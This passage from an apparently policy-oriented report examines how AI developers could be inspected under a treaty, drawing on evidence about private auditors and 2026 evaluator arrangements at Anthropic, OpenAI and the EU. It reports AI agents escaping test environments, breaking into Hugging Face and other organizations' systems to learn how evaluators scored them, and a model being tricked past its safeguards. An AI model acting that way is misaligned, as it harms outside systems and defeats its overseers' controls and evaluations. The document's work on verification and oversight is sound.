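These shares are accurate only if auditors rarely reported violations that did not exist. They also include carelessness as well as dishonesty, since an auditor who took no sample had found no violation to conceal. Even so, the change is large enough to determine whether a private inspector is worth having.

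Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in wastewater, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in over 70 percent of cases. It did so in less than 10 percent of cases when a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit. Accurate reports changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them, so honest monitors would probably do little to improve behavior under an AI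 treaty without a credible penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The changes probably depend on one another. A plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, even if the fee comes from a central pool. Without backchecks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had no randomly selected group without it for comparison.

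The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the changes cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The weakness of the old system may be as instructive for an AI treaty as the success of the new one, because Gujarat already had certification, limited terms and the threat of disqualification, and its auditors still concealed or missed about two thirds of violations.

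### Who pays and who returns

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as child labor, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. These audits can fail badly. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries by a single auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared repeated audits of the same factory, so that lasting differences between good and bad employers would not affect the results. Auditors recorded 8 percent fewer violations (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5) when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They recorded 4 percent fewer when the team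 included someone who had inspected the factory before.

The makeup of a team mattered about as much. Teams with more audit training recorded more violations, and teams with at least one woman recorded 5 to 7 percent more. Experience also helped, although each additional year added less.

An 8 percent difference is very small compared with the Gujarat results. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had less control than a Gujarat plant, which also chose its auditor. The study also had no backchecks, so comparing audit reports would not reveal violations that auditors missed regardless of who paid them.

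Nobody assigned the payment terms in Short and colleagues' data at random, so the study can't rule out hidden differences, although interviews gave the researchers no reason to think that brands made the worst factories pay. Still, the findings about payment and returning auditors both point in the same direction as the experiment. Tirole's model predicted that long relationships would make collusion easier, but Short and colleagues also suggest a more innocent explanation for the finding about returning auditors, who tend to look where they looked before.

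### A company's own inspectors against outside firms

The nearest commercial equivalent of direct inspection is a brand sending its own employees to audit its suppliers. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied about 11,000 audits for a global clothing brand that used both employees and outside firms. The brand chose and paid the outside firms, so its suppliers had no commercial leverage over those firms.

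In a comparison of similar audits, the brand's employees nevertheless recorded 57 percent more new violations than the outside auditors, or about 6.5 per audit instead of 4.3. A calculation using more than 10,000 of the audits put the gap at under 30 percent, so its size depends on the method. Outside auditors may have worked less hard, or factory managers may have been less open with them. An authority that hires and pays its own contractors has dealt with capture but may still get careless inspections.

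This evidence comes from one brand, which had a strong commercial interest in learning the truth. Palmarozzo points out that an employer that preferred to hide violations could use its control over its staff to hide them. The result is therefore better evidence for using a treaty organization's own inspectors than for using a national regulator whose government wants its AI companies to win.

After the brand began using its own employees for some audits in a country, the outside firms there recorded 21 percent more new violations at the same factories, probably because they expected the brand to compare their work with its employees' work. A treaty body with a small staff could use this effect by sending officials to a minority of sites and contractors to the rest.

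Replacing the whole audit firm uncovered about 20 percent more new violations than replacing only the lead auditor with a colleague. The benefit was greatest when the new firm had never visited the factory. The brand's own employees also found less when they audited a factory after their colleagues. A permanent inspectorate could have the same weakness, even with honest staff, and might benefit from having another body inspect occasionally.

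Palmarozzo's dissertation also examined 35,247 audits of companies' quality, safety, environmental and information security systems. Many of these audits moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Remote auditors recorded 25 percent fewer violations than auditors who visited the same site. The table divides the results by how auditors usually find each type of violation.

| Usual method | Violations per visit | Violations per remote audit | Difference |
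|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 1.30 | 1.04 | 20% fewer |
| Observing the site | 0.77 | 0.35 | 55% fewer |

The pandemic may have changed the sites as well as the audits, although the analysis allows for this. If AI inspection is similar, a remote monitor could review activity logs with a moderate loss of quality but would miss much more about cabling, seals and physical security. In the same data, teams of only outside contractors recorded about 10 percent fewer violations than teams of the auditing company's own employees, which is a second, independent sign of a gap between the two groups.

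Suppliers do not necessarily fix the violations that auditors find. Palmarozzo's last chapter reports that they were more likely to do so when the brand that audited them bought a larger share of their output. Harvard Business School's *Publications* lists revised versions of the other two chapters, dated August 2024 and February 2025, as working papers, so their exact estimates may still change.

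### When competition makes auditors lenient

Competition among audit firms can make inspections better or worse. *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of research on financial, regulatory and factory auditors, concludes that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the company, when they hope to sell it other services and when they face more competition.

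The clothing brand's outside auditors improved once they had a rival, which seems to contradict the last point. Palmarozzo attributes the difference to who chooses the inspector. Where drivers choose the garage that tests their car's emissions, a garage can win business by passing dirty cars. The clothing brand wanted strict audits and its suppliers had no say in who did them, so an audit firm gained nothing by being lenient.

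Requiring companies by law to buy audits can lower audit quality. ProMarket's *Mandatory Audits Do Not Provide the Protection Governments Think They Do* describes research by Matthias Breuer, Anthony Le and Felix Vetter on companies legally required to have their accounts audited. These companies turned to lower-quality auditors. The auditing industry grew, but the promised benefits for markets were hard to find. An AI agreement that required developers to hire an auditor but let them choose which one could produce the same result.

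### Three official inquiries

The next three cases come from inquiries, which investigate disasters and scandals rather than the thousands of inspections that go well. The cases therefore can't show how often private inspectors fail, but they do show several ways it can happen.

| Inspector | Who chose it? | Who paid? | Who checked its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection companies in Iraq's Oil-for-Food Programme | UN officials | The UN, with money from Iraqi oil sales | The UN office that ran the program, and UN internal auditors |
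| Ship classification societies | The shipowner, from societies approved by the ship's flag state | The shipowner | The flag state, and inspectors in foreign ports |
| Boeing employees who certified Boeing aircraft for the government | Boeing, under procedures the government had approved | Boeing | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |

**Oil-for-Food.** From 1996 to 2003 the United Nations let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil and spend most of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The UN hired a Dutch company, Saybolt, to measure the oil that tankers loaded. It hired Lloyd's Register of Britain, and later the Swiss company Cotecna, to confirm that the goods arrived. Iraq did not choose these companies or negotiate their fees, so the companies should have been fairly independent.

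A committee led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, investigated the program in 2004 and 2005. It found that the UN had broken its own bidding rules and let politics influence its decision when it chose the first contractors. The committee also criticized Cotecna for concealing its continuing relationship with the son of Secretary-General Kofi Annan, but did not find enough evidence that Annan had influenced the contract. A public authority that appoints the inspector can also have conflicts of interest.

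Bribery also occurred. In 2001 the tanker *Essex* twice took on extra oil after Saybolt's inspector had approved the load. US Senate investigators later published evidence that Iraq had paid the inspector about $105,000, a small sum compared with the value of the oil.

Most of the fraud did not require bribing an inspector. The Volcker committee calculated that Iraq collected about $1.8 billion in illegal payments from the companies it traded with, mainly by inflating the prices of imported goods and having the suppliers pay back the difference. Cotecna's job was to confirm that the goods had arrived, so overpriced goods could pass its inspections. A contractor hired only to count AI chips could miss a forbidden training run in the same way.

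**Classification societies.** The state where a ship is registered, its flag state, must ensure that it meets international safety rules. Most flag states delegate much of this work to classification societies, private organizations that set technical standards for ships and survey them. A shipowner who dislikes one society can move to another, though the main societies have agreed on rules to stop owners from switching to avoid overdue repairs.

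In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off the coast of France and spilled about 20,000 tons of oil. French marine accident investigators attributed the breakup to a hull weakened by corrosion. A surveyor from the Italian classification society RINA had noticed corrosion the month before but let the ship keep sailing. French courts convicted RINA, the oil company Total and others over the pollution, and the country's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

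RINA had argued that it shared Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it was acting for Malta. The French courts rejected this because RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the trial. In 2020 the European Union's highest court considered a similar claim after a ferry that RINA had certified for Panama sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. It ruled that such certification work does not normally count as exercising public power, so RINA could not use Panama's immunity to avoid a lawsuit. An AI company might prefer a private monitor to an international organization because it could sue the monitor, but not the organization, over a leak. But the risk of such lawsuits might make a monitor hesitate to accuse anyone.

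Shipping also has a working system of backchecks. Officials in the ports a ship visits can board it, look for defects and detain it until the owner makes repairs. Regional groups of port authorities publish detention records for each flag state and classification society, so a careless society risks its reputation. This is the only example here in which one country's officials routinely check private inspectors who work for another country. It would be hard to copy for AI because a data center, unlike a ship, never enters the foreign inspector's territory.

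**Boeing.** The FAA has long relied on aircraft makers' employees to do part of its certification work. Under a system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused automatic flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

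The FAA had delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project advanced. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans and eventually delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500.

In a simulator test, a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, long enough to lose the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of this result and did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

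Boeing employed its representatives, so they were much less independent than a certified monitor would be. The FAA's difficulty in following a complex design is more relevant to AI. As an authority delegates more technical work, it may lose the expertise it needs to notice when a delegate leaves something out. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the representatives individually and banned company supervisors from interfering with them, but kept the system of delegation.

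### The case for delegating

Congress had a practical reason to keep delegation. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all certification in-house would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. A committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary judged the delegation system effective and recommended improving it rather than ending it. American flying had become very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on company employees, though better aircraft and training contributed too.

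Other authorities had similarly weak alternatives. A small flag state can't keep engineers in every major port, while a classification society can spread that cost over thousands of ships. Saybolt had staff who measured tanker cargoes for a living, and the UN had none. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the High Court turned to private auditors only after official inspections had disappointed it. It would be unfair to compare private inspectors with an ideal public inspectorate, because the real alternative is often no inspection at all.

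Private organizations can also offer skills and speed in inspecting AI. They can pay salaries that few governments can match, hire for a single task and change their methods without waiting for member states to agree on a budget. This flexibility would be valuable because an AI test can become obsolete within months. The OPCW, by contrast, needed a decision by its members to rehire its own former inspectors.

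Few suitable people are available, however. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a profession of independent auditors, either nonprofit or commercial, under public oversight. It would borrow safeguards from financial auditing, such as public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to an audited company. But many of the best-qualified people have ties to AI developers. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, while admitting them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. The proposal would therefore allow exceptions that auditors justify and disclose.

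These safeguards are sensible, but the Gujarat experiment is a reason not to rely on them alone. They would restrict an auditor's outside interests but leave its main conflict of interest, which is that it wants the client to hire it again. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that publishing the terms of an audit may help when the client pays. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would address the problem more directly, and such a fund should be easy to administer because there are few frontier developers.

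### A rule for dividing the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing inspection systems to decide which AI audits governments should do themselves. Eight are American: certification of passenger aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors; and financial checks on company accounts and on securities. The ninth is the European Union's system for auditing large online platforms.

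Every audit can be divided into three steps: designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. A government can take part in all three, as it does for aircraft, or leave most of the work to private firms. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and public officials only check the firms.

Stein and colleagues then propose a rule for assigning each step:

1. Ask how critical it is. A step is more critical if mistakes could seriously harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if the evidence is sensitive or if a company's claims are expensive to verify. Critical steps need the most independent auditor, usually a public body or someone it appoints.
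2. If the step is less critical, ask who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, or could acquire them.
3. Match the step to the auditor that best meets these needs.

A government can inspect a few large developers itself, but it will need private help if there are many companies to audit.

Under this rule, public bodies would take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could check a developer's management and security and run "black-box" tests, in which the tester sends a model questions and sees only its answers. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for its share of the work, more than the OPCW's entire inspectorate.

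The rule is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on how governments have divided the work, not on how well the inspections turned out. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure effectiveness. They assume that a system works when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. Aircraft certification is a difficult case for that assumption, because an authority can be formally responsible for a judgment and still depend on the company for nearly everything it knows. Stein and colleagues classify certification as an area where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, yet the FAA had left 79 of 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

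Inspection is harder under an international agreement because a rival state might help its companies deceive the inspector. None of the evidence on private auditors covers that situation. All nine systems operate within a jurisdiction where a public authority can license auditors, demand documents and punish companies, and most of the evidence comes from similar settings or from brands that can drop a supplier. The regulator in Gujarat wanted to know which plants were polluting, whereas a government that had secretly approved a forbidden training run would want the auditor to fail. It could pressure a domestic audit firm or refuse visas to a foreign one.

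Rivalry between states also makes it harder to choose a public body. Stein and colleagues would have public officials run the most sensitive tests because officials are more independent of the developer. Under a treaty, a rival state might not believe the host state's officials, and the host might not let international officials near the model. States would therefore find it hardest to agree on whose officials should run the tests that most need a public inspector.

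## How AI companies are inspected in 2026

In 2026, most outsiders who examine frontier AI developers work for private organizations that the developers have invited. No public authority has yet certified these organizations as monitors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes a field with no accreditation, no shared rules on conflicts of interest and no settled answer to who is liable when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Government institutes also test models, usually by agreement with the developer, but since August the European Commission has been able to demand access.

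These arrangements are good evidence of what companies will tolerate and how much an outsider can find out. They are weaker evidence of how inspections would work under a treaty, because most of the access is recent, voluntary or domestic, and no government relies on the resulting reports to judge whether a rival is keeping an agreement.

### METR inside Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

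Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access to its internal systems. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to these systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

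Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them. The METR team also cannot share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

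Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was removed. These terms followed hard bargaining, and Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

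METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, it therefore has no paying client to please. But it still depends on the companies, because it cannot study unreleased models without their permission.

Early in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with the companies had influenced the terms of the assessment. A company could withdraw silently, and METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions.

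Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and some METR employees have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify an accountant from an audit.

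Gyges is right about authority, but METR's right to publish gives it some leverage, since Anthropic would have to explain publicly why it had ended access that it had just advertised. That might deter Anthropic from evicting METR over one awkward report, but probably not if the company's survival were at stake or it faced a government order. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied that it had meant to claim to audit anyone or provide meaningful oversight.

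Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. The company is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, is in the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Readers therefore can't tell how much an independent evaluator saw, or whether it needed approval to publish, without knowing its terms.

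### Conclusions without the evidence

METR has already published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work is separate from the embedded team's and began well before it. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

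Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, according to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would give other developers a way to go faster, and so increase the risks METR was worried about.

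This argument is reasonable, and it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. An outsider cannot tell how much each influenced the company, and an international inspectorate would have the same difficulty.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Publishing an unwelcome judgment is better evidence of a monitor's independence than a contract is. But this was a mild test, because the judgment concerned a warning threshold, not a violation. The Chinese government would also have little reason to accept an American nonprofit's conclusions about an American company without seeing the evidence.

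### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations and agreed on a separate assignment with each.

| Assessor | Assignment | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it may freely talk to |
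| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | No publication of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining the models' inner workings | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

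OpenAI says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on the assignment. It also says the program supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce employees, each approved by OpenAI, will work at the company for six weeks from early December. They will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one internal one, and read the models' raw written reasoning. They can ask OpenAI for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace.

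OpenAI will receive the report before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can state publicly whether the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. This lets people outside management see the evidence, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a more serious weakness, because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased.

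Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because it dislikes a finding. The rule about interviews is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that the company had skipped a test, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but asking for confirmation could reveal what the engineer said and perhaps who the engineer was.

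Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

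The program falls short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the four assignments useful but points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first task in Amodei's proposal and is the one closest to verifying a treaty. Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract research than inspection.

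Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on companies' decisions. The agreements at OpenAI partly address access but contain much less about what the company must do with a bad result.

### What three investigators established in six days

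In an earlier investigation, OpenAI gave private monitors limited access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let in two employees of the nonprofit METR and a researcher from another nonprofit. They had two days on site at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, estimated that about 700 agents had taken part and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test. Outsiders could not have worked this out from Hugging Face's data alone, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of what the agents had written. The report gave the public an account of a serious incident that did not depend entirely on the company responsible.

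The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them. They admitted that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes both admissions and concludes that the study was hardly complete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had disclosed the agents' weaknesses themselves.

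Government inspectors would have had the same problem with the volume of records. A treaty body could reduce the problem by having people reread a random sample of the records the AI agents had analyzed, which would at least give an estimate of the agents' error rate. The treaty body would also need a right to return, since the METR team got four of its six days only because OpenAI chose to invite it back.

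The investigation was also easier than investigating a secret violation would be. OpenAI knew the incident was public and had an interest in showing that it was cooperating, and the investigators knew roughly what to look for. If OpenAI had been hiding a forbidden training run, it could have left the relevant records out of what it handed over.

### Two accounts of the dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

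According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because most of the evidence is private. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned work.

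Whoever is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after working with a monitor may answer the next monitor's questions as briefly as possible. The November rules clarify which conversations OpenAI permits, but they do so by letting OpenAI approve who takes part.

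Anthropic, by contrast, encouraged its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. METR had also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These terms are better for an inspector, but a company can still withdraw them. Employees would be safer if a law protected them when they answered an inspector's questions. Whistleblower laws usually protect reports to public authorities, not to private organizations like METR.

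### Government tests and the Illinois audit law

The British government tests AI models through its AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department does so through what is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff are public employees, and companies do not pay them for favorable results. But the institutes have generally tested American companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so each company decides whether to give them access.

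The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured its skills in biology, computer security and software. They also found that users could trick it into giving answers its safeguards should have blocked, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Two governments had thus examined a company's product together and reported a flaw, but they were close allies and neither suspected the other of helping the company hide anything.

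Government testers can be as skilled as private ones. In 2025 CAISI's specialists found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought an attacker could not exploit the weaknesses, then combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents this as a successful partnership. The testers had early access to the product and were helping OpenAI fix it, so the company had good reason to cooperate.

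Early in 2025 the American institute also tried delegating tests, choosing Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, as its first outside evaluator. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them for any developer that asked. The developer could choose whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Scale argued that this would spare the government the cost of building its own testing facilities. Such an arrangement may help developers improve their products, but it would be useless for verification because a developer could keep a bad result to itself.

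Illinois will be the first American state to make audits compulsory. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law delegates inspection to these auditors. If developers can still choose and pay them, the Gujarat experiment suggests that the state should add backchecks before it relies on their reports. Nobody will know how the audits work in practice until at least 2028.

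### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including those that American companies sell in Europe. The Commission can evaluate a model to check compliance when the company's documents leave doubt, or to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole Union. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model through the interface that software developers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

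The table compares these powers with the two private arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the inspectors?** | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves each person | The Commission |
| **Who pays?** | METR takes no fee | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs | The Commission, with public money |
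| **What can they see?** | Most internal systems used to assess risk | A few models and selected tests and records | The model, including its source code |
| **Who can hold back findings?** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal models stay private | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| **Who can end the access?** | Anthropic | The pilot ends after six weeks, and OpenAI must agree to any extension | A company that refuses risks a fine |

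The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. No private monitor has comparable power to compel answers. However, the Act's provision on evaluations covers access to models and does not mention placing inspectors in a developer's offices. The METR team can talk to engineers at their desks every day, so it may have a better chance than the Commission of learning which questions to ask.

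The Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters summarized on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and entered other organizations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could examine a product on the European market but not the experiments that produced it, and those experiments are what an agreement limiting AI development would most need to cover.

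The European Commission's oversight is the nearest current example of a foreign authority examining American AI companies. It works without the American government's formal consent because the Commission can test a model from Brussels and the companies want to sell in Europe. The American government could still resist. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that targeted American technology companies. That December the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four other Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American online platforms to censor. Those disputes were about digital taxes and online speech, but they show that a government can retaliate against a foreign regulator even if the regulator never asks to enter its territory.

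The Commission's power also depends on developers wanting to sell in Europe. It could not use the same method on a company that stayed out of the European market, and China could not use it on an American developer that sells nothing in China. Inspectors need no one's permission when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, as several Chinese companies do. METR says it produced three reports on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen with "no company involvement". Such tests reveal nothing about models that the developer has kept private.

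Public and private inspectors also draw on the same small group of specialists. According to its website, METR provides technical assistance to the EU's AI Office and is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, while also assessing the companies that these bodies examine. Governments may have no other quick way to get the expertise. But a government report and a private one may then be less independent than they seem, so the private report would be a weaker check on the government one.

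### Checking chips in other countries

American officials already visit foreign sites to check computer hardware. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced AI chips and posts export control officers abroad, who carry out "end-use checks". They visit a buyer before or after a shipment to confirm that the buyer is genuine and still has the goods. When the goods are AI chips in a data center, these checks closely resemble the basic chip count in a treaty inspection.

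These are direct inspections that need the host government's consent. In China, officers have to arrange visits through the Ministry of Commerce, and for years China delayed many of them. Under a policy the bureau adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, the bureau can put the buyer on a list that makes American exports to it more difficult. After another 60 days it can move the buyer to the Entity List, which usually means exporters need a license they are unlikely to get.

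The change had quick results. By that December, China had allowed enough checks for the bureau to take more than 20 Chinese buyers off the first list. A similar threat had helped open China to American audit inspectors that August. Russia, already under heavy sanctions, had much less to lose. It had not cooperated, and the bureau moved nine Russian buyers to the Entity List.

Under a 2024 rule, the bureau also lets foreign data centers apply for standing approval to receive American chips if they accept on-site reviews by American officials. Officials therefore already have consent to inspect if they later become suspicious.

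Staffing limits what these checks can achieve. According to a 2023 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, a single export control officer was then responsible for Southeast Asia, a region that smugglers were using to send AI chips to China. With one officer covering the region, the chance that an inspector would visit, q in the deterrence formula, was low. An officer who does visit can confirm that the chips are present but cannot tell from their serial numbers whether a Chinese company is renting them over the internet.

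The checks are also one-sided. The United States can ask to see American chips in a Malaysian or Chinese data center because it controlled their sale, but China has no similar claim to count chips in Virginia.

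## Designs for an international AI inspectorate

Only a treaty could give other governments, or an international staff, a matching right to count chips in the United States. Researchers have published several designs for international inspection, which differ mainly in how they divide the work among treaty staff, governments, private monitors and machines. Each design answers at least one sovereignty objection, but not all of them.

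### A council led by two rivals

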